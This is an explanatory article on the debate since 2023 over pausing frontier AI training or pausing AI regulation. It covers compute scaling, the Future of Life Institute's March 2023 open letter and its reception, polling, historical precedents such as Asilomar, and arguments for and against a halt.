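# Pausing AI development and pausing AI regulation: the debate since 2023

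## What a pause means and why ChatGPT raised the question

A pause in AI development is a halt to training AI systems above some level of capability, so that rules and safety research can catch up. Other AI work and the use of existing systems continue. A pause in AI regulation is a halt to making, applying or enforcing rules on AI while the technology continues to advance. Its supporters usually argue that they need to learn more first. The two are easy to confuse because supporters of both use the word "pause" and give much the same reason, that they need time. Both became active political questions in the months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

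### How developers train a large model

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text. Developers start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a parameter. Developers feed the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), have it predict each token from the ones before, and adjust the parameters slightly when it predicts wrongly. To predict text well, the network has to learn a good deal about grammar, facts and computer code, which nobody writes into it by hand. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A second stage, post-training, needs less computation and more human labour. In one common form,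 people rate the model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both training stages for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model did equally well on average before and after the human-feedback stage. Its exam ability therefore seems to have come mostly from pre-training, the long and expensive run that a development pause would have had to stop in 2023.

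Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a simple estimate: about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, compute is therefore roughly

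C ≈ 6 × N × D

so that a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens come to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. When they divided the compute well between a bigger model and more data, the loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 11 per cent. Although each gain was small, the pattern held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and lower loss has gone along with better performance on tasks from language understanding to writing code. Before paying for a larger training run, a company could estimate how much the run would lower the loss. OpenAI did so with GPT-4, accurately predicting its final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth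 of the compute.

A model's abilities are harder to predict than its loss. OpenAI also accurately forecast GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems, but conceded that some capabilities remain hard to predict. On one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. So developers in 2023 could predict general progress fairly reliably, but were poor at predicting particular dangers.

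Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training compute has risen 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because companies spent more. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model it estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating from past growth, Epoch AI expected the total to reach roughly 30 in early 2027 and to pass 200 by early 2030, so a threshold that covers one company when legislators write it can cover many a few years later.

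Compute has also become a worse measure of capability since 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to letting models compute for longer before they answer, neither of which shows up in the size of the pre-training run. Studies also suggest that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance about threefold each year, though the true figure could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. At threefold a year, the reduction over a six-month pause is a factor of about 1.7, which hardly matters. Over three years it is a factor of 27, and a fixed limit on training compute would no longer keep capabilities close to their level at the start of the pause.

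### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Language models existed before November 2022, but ChatGPT let anyone type to one. It had a million users within five days, Fortune (2023) reported. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Reuters, 2023) cited an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, with about 13 million visitors a day. TikTok had taken nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years, according to Wodecki's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (2023). The UBS figures are rough, because the bank used outside data on web traffic rather than OpenAI's own counts, and Wodecki reported its total as 123 million.

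GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored in the bottom 10 per cent. GPT-4 still invented facts, and it ranked below 95 per cent of human contestants in competitive programming. But the improvement on the bar exam gave people a concrete reason to ask what the next model would do.

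OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, citing competition and safety. Anyone who wanted to halt the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 therefore had no public figure to use as a limit.

ChatGPT posed a different problem for legislators in the European Union. They were finishing the AI Act, which sorted systems by intended use, but a chatbot that can mark essays, screen job applicants or write software has no single intended use. In February, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that it was "simply impossible to predict" what risks such models would bring.

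### Two pauses and four questions

Proposed pauses differ in who would stop, what they would stop doing, how long they would stop, and what would end the pause.

In a development pause, the companies able to train frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) would stop training them. The best-known proposal is the open letter of March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the six-month halt would cover only "a very small pool of actors" and only the training of models larger than GPT-4. Other research and the use of systems already on the market would continue. The institute suggested that a threshold of training compute could determine which models were covered.

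Its answer on how the pause would end was weaker. The institute proposed six months, but it wanted companies to spend the time agreeing on safer ways to proceed and governments to build up oversight, and it conceded that this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A fixed end date is easy to check, but it may arrive with nothing done. Ending the pause only when companies have met a condition would tie it to its purpose, but somebody would have to judge whether they had met it, and the pause might never end.

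Legislators and regulators can pause AI regulation at several points. A parliament can put off writing a planned law, or pass it and delay the date when companies must comply. A regulator can decline to use a power it has, and a national legislature can forbid regional ones to act. Some of these pauses end on a set date, and others last until technical standards or better evidence are ready. A condition such as "until we understand the technology" is hard to test, especially when the technology keeps changing. A pause requires a decision to hold back, so a legislature that has not got round to AI is not pausing, although the two can look alike from outside.

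A person can consistently want either pause, both or neither. Some people may want companies to stop training so that legislators have time to act, while others may oppose any halt to training but still want rules immediately. Two related measures are neither kind of pause. Pacing deliberately slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. An order to take a finished product off the market stops its use in one place, but the developer can keep training the next one.

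### The Collingridge dilemma

Both pauses rest on a claim about timing, and the usual reference for it is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. Collingridge set two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms: people must know that the harm is coming, and they must still be able to change the technology. The two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to say what to change. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but too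 much else depends on the car for anyone to change it cheaply.

This problem does not settle when a government should act, so people can cite it on both sides. Those who most fear losing control of the technology conclude that rules should come early, while it is still easy to change, and those who most fear acting in ignorance conclude that governments should wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* restates the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". It strengthens the case for waiting by adding that rules can become entrenched too, so governments that act too early may be stuck with measures that do not work.

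A development pause would give people time to learn about AI while it is still easy to change, but how much they would learn depends on how a technology's effects become known. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, these effects become evident only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. If so, a halt to training would teach people little about the next model, though it would give them longer to study the current one, which stays in use. Under a regulatory pause, people would learn more as use spreads, but they would also become more dependent on the technology.

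Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless. He recommended decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to correct, rather than rushing or waiting. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later scholars often cite the dilemma but engage much less with his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and not depending on a few very large installations. Helberger and Diakopoulos made a similar argument about AI. They warned against hastily fixing risk categories in a part of the law that is difficult to change, and proposed that providers of very large models regularly monitor for new risks.

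Croy reasonably objects that correctability costs money, and that someone who cannot predict harms at all cannot say how much to spend on it. He thinks people can forecast the effects of most technologies to some degree before it is too late to act. That fits AI in 2023 fairly well, when developers could forecast a model's loss but not its effects on schools or elections. His objection also means that a pause of either kind requires at least a rough estimate of what would be lost if it turned out to be a mistake.

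### The 1975 Asilomar conference

The Future of Life Institute cited the halt to some recombinant DNA research before the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for its proposal. Recombinant DNA is genetic material spliced together from different organisms, and some scientists feared that it could turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to hold off on certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium (a halt for a set period or until stated conditions are met), according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and concluded, though not unanimously,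 that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the guidelines in July 1976, with stronger containment for riskier experiments. The halt covered certain experiments in one field, and a single conference could fulfill its stated purpose.

Conditions favoured the pause on recombinant DNA research in ways that do not carry over to AI. A small number of mostly academic laboratories did the work. The NIH paid for the vast majority of the projects and could withdraw its support, whereas the companies that train frontier models raise their own money. The number of laboratories matters least, since very few companies could train a model beyond GPT-4 either, and commercial pressure matters more. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) dates the steady growth in products from the mid-1980s, a decade after the conference, while OpenAI in 2023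 was already keeping technical details from its competitors. Berg, who was not writing about AI, doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops, partly because they were "beset with economic self-interest", a description that also fits AI.

Researchers have since carried out hundreds of millions of these experiments with no documented harm to public health, so a critic of pauses can fairly say that the halt guarded against very little. Berg still thought it worthwhile, because scientists won the public's trust by raising the alarm against their own interest. Federal, state and local legislators proposed various controls on the research during the 1970s, but none became law, so in this case a voluntary development pause helped scientists avoid regulation.

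## The March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) turned a development pause into a public issue. It is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not manage this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

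The institute complained that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It listed harms ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people, and objected to "unelected tech leaders" deciding whether to risk them. It also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their compute. The institute agreed and said that this point had come.

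During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial and a very high one for models whose developers could not predict all their capabilities. Researchers would shift to making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Developers would also help policymakers set up new regulators, liability rules and a way to track large pools of computing power.

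### Who wrote it and who signed

The founders of the Future of Life Institute include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The institute said in its FAQs that its staff wrote the letter and consulted the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits and experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

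The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The Future of Life Institute's May 2023 list of prominent signatories has three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but nobody from OpenAI or its rival Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded. Most of the people who could have carried out the pause had not signed the letter.

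Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatures on 29 March, the day the press took up the letter. The institute's later figures conflict. Akhil (2023) reported over 30,000 signatures in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* on 31 March, but the institute's official count was only 27,565 on 5 May. That count had reached 31,810 by August 2026, so the great majority of signatories signed in the first six weeks.

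Some of the early names were false. Anthony Aguirre, then the institute's vice-president, confirmed that the signatures of Bill Gates and of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were fakes, according to Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. The institute removed them and tightened its checks, but Altman's name reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's seems to have appeared at the top of the list. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* also lists China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter, among the false names. The institute blamed people who had shared the letter on social media before the agreed date, when it was not ready to check names. The mistake was awkward because a genuine signature from Altman would have meant that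 the leading company was willing to stop.

### Deciding which models were more powerful than GPT-4

The institute did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter. In its FAQs, it suggested a compute threshold, saying that most researchers regarded compute as a good proxy for a model's power. It gave no number for the threshold, and OpenAI had not published a compute figure for GPT-4.

In April the institute reproduced an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, who put GPT-4's training compute at about eight times that of the next largest model, Google's Minerva, and about 70 times that of GPT-3. If Cottier was right, a limit set at GPT-4's level would at first have constrained OpenAI far more than anyone else, because its competitors could have trained models several times larger than their biggest without breaking the pause.

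Compute would also have been the wrong thing to limit if companies had found other ways to improve their models. Altman thought they would, as Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* less than four weeks after the letter's date. He was mostly wrong in the short run, since developers went on to spend far more on training, though post-training later accounted for more of the gains.

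Verification was even less developed. The institute wanted governments to monitor computing in data centres, and wanted chips to have built-in software that could alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. Neither system was in place in March 2023, so for most or all of a six-month pause, outsiders would have had to rely on the companies' assurances that they were complying.

### "Policymaking in the Pause"

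On 12 April the institute followed the letter with a policy brief, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which made seven recommendations to governments:

1. Require independent auditors to test and certify powerful general-purpose systems before companies release them. The institute took the EU's planned "conformity assessments" as a model and criticised the United States for relying on a voluntary framework.
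2. Make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on a full risk assessment, and require suppliers, including cloud companies, to check who their customers are.
3. Set up national AI agencies that can decide which systems need oversight, audit them and enforce the rules.
4. Hold developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
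5. Require developers to watermark their models, so that they can trace leaked copies. Someone had leaked Meta's LLaMA model to the internet in early March.
6. Spend more public money on technical safety research. The institute cited an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers worldwide, against nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022.
7. Develop standards for identifying AI-generated content, and require companies to disclose when a person is talking to a chatbot.

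Only the second of these would directly stop a company from starting a training run. The rest are ordinary regulation, which governments could adopt with or without a pause. The institute offered the list "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". It said a pause would "hold the moving target still" while governments laid the foundations.

The institute also changed the terms of the pause in the brief. In the letter, it had asked for at least six months, so a company could have complied by September 2023. In the brief, it said it had called on laboratories to pause until they had protocols ensuring that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. That request has no end date, and the institute did not say who would decide whether the protocols were good enough.

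### Why people signed

Signing the letter was weak evidence that a person wanted or expected a six-month halt. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories about their reasons. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with publicly available addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through in-person conversations and the others through short forms.

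Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected a six-month pause. Most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears, and talked instead about misinformation, fraud, people growing attached to chatbots, weapons and lost jobs. But they agreed that development was going too fast and that it was worth saying so in public.

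Signatories hoped for different things from the letter, depending on whom they wanted to reach. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, cared more about regulators and said a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Others mainly wanted to alert the public. James Koppel, whose main worry was human extinction, would have done a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously".

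Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample was very small and biased. About three-quarters of those they wrote to did not contribute, and the institute had personally recruited many of the early signatories, who may differ from the thousands who signed online later. The interviews also took place weeks after the letter came out, when it was fairly clear that nobody would stop, so interviewees may have remembered their expectations as lower than they had been.

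Some evidence from the time suggests that the institute itself doubted laboratories would pause. In its newsletter of 31 March, it asked readers how likely laboratories were to do so under commercial and geopolitical pressure. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

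### What the public thought

Americans favoured a pause more than many of the letter's signatories did. YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 US adults on 3 April. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine per cent said they would, 41 per cent strongly and 28 per cent somewhat.

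Because the question mentioned only one side, YouGov tried three versions a few days later, assigning each at random to about a third of 1,000 adult citizens. Rethink Priorities, a research group, ran a poll in April with a more neutral introduction. AI Impacts, another research group, lists a 2023 poll that asked about a pause with legal force.

| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
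|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | Over 1,000 technology leaders want a pause, citing "profound risks" | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Same poll | The wording of 3 April | 61% | 19% |
| Same poll | The wording of 3 April, plus critics' claim that the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | "Some" technology leaders want a pause and others disagree | 51% | 25% |
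| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 2023, listed by AI Impacts | A "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

The three versions in the second poll gave results within a few points of each other, which is within the margin of error for groups of about 330 people. The result for the original wording was eight points lower than on 3 April, so the sample, the order of the questions or the few days between polls seems to have mattered more than the critics' argument.

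Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least about two to one in every version. But YouGov's questions did not mention GPT-4 or training runs, and people who had not read the letter could interpret "some kinds of AI development" in many ways. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 per cent of adults worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and that more people expected good from AI than expected harm. A politician could reasonably have concluded that a pause would be popular but would not win many votes.

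*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. The poll does not show whether support for a pause has changed since 2023, because people can think AI is developing too fast without wanting to halt it. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

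### No laboratory stopped

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune reported on the letter on 29 March. Altman responded at an MIT event in mid-April. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as saying that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that an earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and said, "We are not and won't for some time."

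This was not a pause in the institute's sense, because Altman did not promise to hold off for six months, offered no way to check, and described OpenAI's existing plans rather than a change to them. He also said that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, but that delayed only the release of a finished model. Meanwhile, Google was developing its next model, Gemini, as The Decoder (2023) noted in June. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

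Musk signed the letter, then in July 2023 announced his own AI company, xAI, which later developed Grok-3. He may still have been sincere, since a person can want everyone to stop but be unwilling to stop alone. But the announcement made it easier to suspect that some signatories wanted time to catch up.

Leaders of the companies were more willing to sign a warning that committed them to nothing specific. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities quoted it in full when it polled Americans on it in June. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, reported that this time Altman did sign. The statement set no deadline and did not mention training, so he could agree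 with all of it and continue developing AI.

In *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps*, the Future of Life Institute supported the statement, which it had not written, and proposed international agreements modelled on nuclear and biological weapons treaties, audits before large training runs, and official approval before release. It repeated its call for a pause on systems significantly beyond the current best, this time without specifying a length. Two months after the letter, the institute saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

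When the six months ran out in September 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) collected statements from signatories. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, said there had been plenty of talk and "photo opportunities" but no new laws, and that no major company had committed to being open about its training data. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure to train larger models.

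### Whether the letter moved governments

Both reviews were more positive about governments. In September 2023 the institute pointed to hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act. In March 2024 Aguirre added President Biden's executive order on AI, the first global AI Safety Summit, held in Britain, and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act. Tegmark credited the letter more directly, telling Albergotti that it had succeeded in "bringing about this sorely needed conversation" and that Senate hearings followed.

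All these events came after the letter, but they also came after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which prompted the letter and gave politicians a reason to act even without it. The EU was already negotiating the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and the British government published its AI white paper in the same week as the letter, too soon for the letter to have prompted it.

Better evidence of influence comes from officials who responded to the letter by name. Members of the European Parliament answered it in April with an open letter of their own. According to the institute's FAQs, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used the pause letter to urge member states to move faster on principles for ethical AI that they had already adopted. These cases show that the letter drew public responses from officials within weeks, but not that it led to any law.

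The letter probably made the subject easier to raise. Tegmark's account of people who had kept quiet for fear of sounding like "Luddite scaremongers" fits what signatories told Struckman and Kupiec, though Tegmark and the signatories all had a stake in the letter's success. It is unclear how much sooner governments acted as a result. Reiner thought the companies had slowed down, but said it was impossible to know whether they would have rushed even faster without the letter.

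Governments took up parts of each of the institute's requests on oversight, testing and safety research, but several governments were already discussing these before the letter. The moratorium was the letter's distinctive request to governments, and none of them imposed one in the following year.

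## Arguments for and against pausing AI development

No laboratory stopped training because of the open letter, but many people who worked on AI responded by publishing arguments for or against a halt. Most did so within weeks, in March and April 2023. A second round followed in September on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page lists the main posts. Nearly everyone on both sides thought AI could do harm, but they disagreed about what researchers, companies and other countries would do during a halt, and what developers would do when it ended.

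### Time for safety research and for rules

Stuart Russell told the World Economic Forum in *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about* that he signed the letter because developers had built a powerful technology without the regulation to go with it. Governments move slowly, he said, and needed a pause to catch up. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, also wanted time to build national and international protections. He wrote that the speed of recent progress had surprised him and that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

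Safety researchers wanted more time to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. In March 2023 an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence called the arrival of GPT-4 "an obvious golden age for alignment work", because researchers finally had models capable enough to test their ideas on. The essayist was much more optimistic about people solving the problem in twenty years than in five, so favoured slowing down immediately.

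Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, doubted that a six-month pause could matter. In their April conversation, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng described artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, as a 50-year journey. LeCun compared safety work on such systems to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist. Their argument depends heavily on the timescale, because six months is 1 per cent of 50 years but 10 per cent of five. AI has advanced so fast since then that 50 years looks far too long.

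Their doubt about the six months has held up better for another reason. A pause starting on the date of the letter would have ended in September 2023, before Biden's executive order in October and the British summit in November. The essayist at Planned Obsolescence worried that companies would go straight back to training after six months and leave people thinking the pause had been for show. The essayist thought outside audits of each new generation of models would be more useful and easier to enforce.

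### Competition between companies

A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and one of them will probably build the more powerful model a few months later anyway. Each company therefore has a reason to continue, even if all of them would rather stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about the dangers of AI for twenty years, wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that many researchers expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would continue if they quit. Six months later Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from halting their work.

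This is a good argument for a halt that covers everybody. OpenAI's short halts in 2026 show that one company can stop alone for a while, but a brief halt harms a company much less than an open-ended one.

In March 2023, a limit at GPT-4's level would have constrained OpenAI far more than its competitors. The essayist at Planned Obsolescence worried that those competitors would use the time to build models as large as GPT-4, and that OpenAI might then respond with a bigger training run than it had planned. Matthew Barnett, who later wrote for the September debate, thought this made the proposal dangerous. According to a reader's summary posted under the essay, he argued that one clear leader is safer than several close rivals because a leader has room to slow down as its models become dangerous.

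OpenAI lost its lead in training compute even without a pause. Epoch AI estimates that xAI was the first company to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. A pause might have ended OpenAI's lead sooner, but Barnett's argument holds only if the leader stays ahead until its models become dangerous.

Ng told LeCun that it was unrealistic to ask laboratories to slow down in such a competitive business. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quoted him as calling the moratorium "a terrible idea", because only governments could enforce it. But if competition prevents companies from stopping, that is a reason for a government to stop them all at once. Ng's case then depends on his other claim, that governments should not halt technologies they do not understand.

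LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone, as they do with cars and aircraft. This distinction does not rule out a training pause as clearly as he seems to have thought, because later in the same conversation he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development rather than research. He also conceded that whether to stop product development "is a question".

### A short halt as preparation for a longer one

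An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence argued that the most important time to pause would come later, when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete. A halt in 2023 would be valuable mostly as a step towards that harder one, because companies and governments could use it to set binding standards and develop tests for dangerous abilities, and people could start to agree on when a longer halt was necessary.

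*We're Not Ready*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case for a ban that one country imposes and enforces only weakly at first. Its writer hoped the ban would show other countries how serious the threat was and so make international enforcement more likely, but had "very low confidence" in this view. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence essay was not convinced that practice was "a good enough reason to pursue a bad policy".

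Others wanted to build the means of enforcement first. One participant in the September debate thought it was not yet possible to monitor an immediate temporary pause, let alone enforce it. Commenting on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, this participant asked governments to start monitoring computing power, make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and commit to an international system of regulation, which would lead to a global moratorium. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with another participant, David Manheim, that countries and international corporations should negotiate the pause together.

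A voluntary six months would hardly have been long enough to build such a system, as the Future of Life Institute itself conceded.

### Yudkowsky's case that six months was far too little

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Reaching the AI of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

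His proposal in TIME was therefore much harsher than the institute's:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and the tracking of every GPU sold
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training, which falls over the years as algorithms improve
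- a willingness to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if its owner is outside the agreement.

The falling ceiling deals with a real weakness in the institute's plan, since better algorithms would steadily erode a fixed limit on compute.

Many readers took the passage on airstrikes as a call for nuclear attacks. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes, and that countries should be willing to carry them out even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent and said he did not expect any government to adopt his plan.

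Belrose (2023) objected in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that enforcing a global moratorium could require a world government, which might become a permanent tyranny. In the comments, she estimated a roughly 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny if a global pause worked, compared with a 1 to 2 per cent risk of catastrophe from an alignment failure. Another participant replied that countries had mostly contained nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections without creating a world dictatorship.

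Someone who accepts Belrose's estimate for tyranny could still support a pause. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction and a pause would remove the whole alignment risk, the pause is worth it when that risk is above 30 to 40 per cent. Under these assumptions, Yudkowsky, who thought death was the obvious outcome, would accept the pause and Belrose would reject it. Most of their disagreement is about how hard alignment is.

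The Future of Life Institute later took a position closer to Yudkowsky's. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories. The proposed prohibition has no end date, but it is narrower than a ban on all large training runs.

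### Whether a pause distracts from present harms

Other critics thought the institute was worrying about the wrong things. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of language models, responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They accused the institute of spreading fear and hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while ignoring that companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but they wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce.

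In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to each of the institute's fears. They thought the real problem was careless use of AI, not the floods of propaganda the institute feared. For example, the news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies rather than replace everyone, and noted that some workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour. They were less worried about losing control of civilisation than about chatbots leaking confidential data and hackers taking over AI assistants that can act on a user's behalf.

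They were right that halting new training does nothing about harm from models already in use. The claim that a pause distracts people is harder to support. The institute's policy brief proposed audits, liability and labelling, which would apply to many present harms, and most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec questioned worried about problems such as misinformation and fraud. The European Parliament also approved the AI Act within a year of the letter, so talk of extinction did not stop legislators from addressing more ordinary risks.

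Ng also made the distraction argument in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, where he thanked Bender and Narayanan for their criticisms of the letter. But he thought most of the AI community was building systems that help people, whereas Gebru and colleagues thought the profit motive was driving the race. Both thought the institute was exaggerating AI's powers, but they disagreed about how far governments should restrain the companies.

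Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that language models could be contained like nuclear weapons. Models were far cheaper to build, and a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA, comparable to GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 laptop. That example is not evidence against a pause limited to models beyond GPT-4, which very few companies could train, but it is more relevant to a long pause, because more developers would be able to train models above the limit as costs fell.

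### The benefits that a pause would delay

Ng argued that a pause would do harm by delaying models better than GPT-4, which he expected to help people in education, health care and many other fields. LeCun compared the proposal to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. He blamed that suppression for the empire's decline from a leader in mathematics and science to an intellectual backwater.

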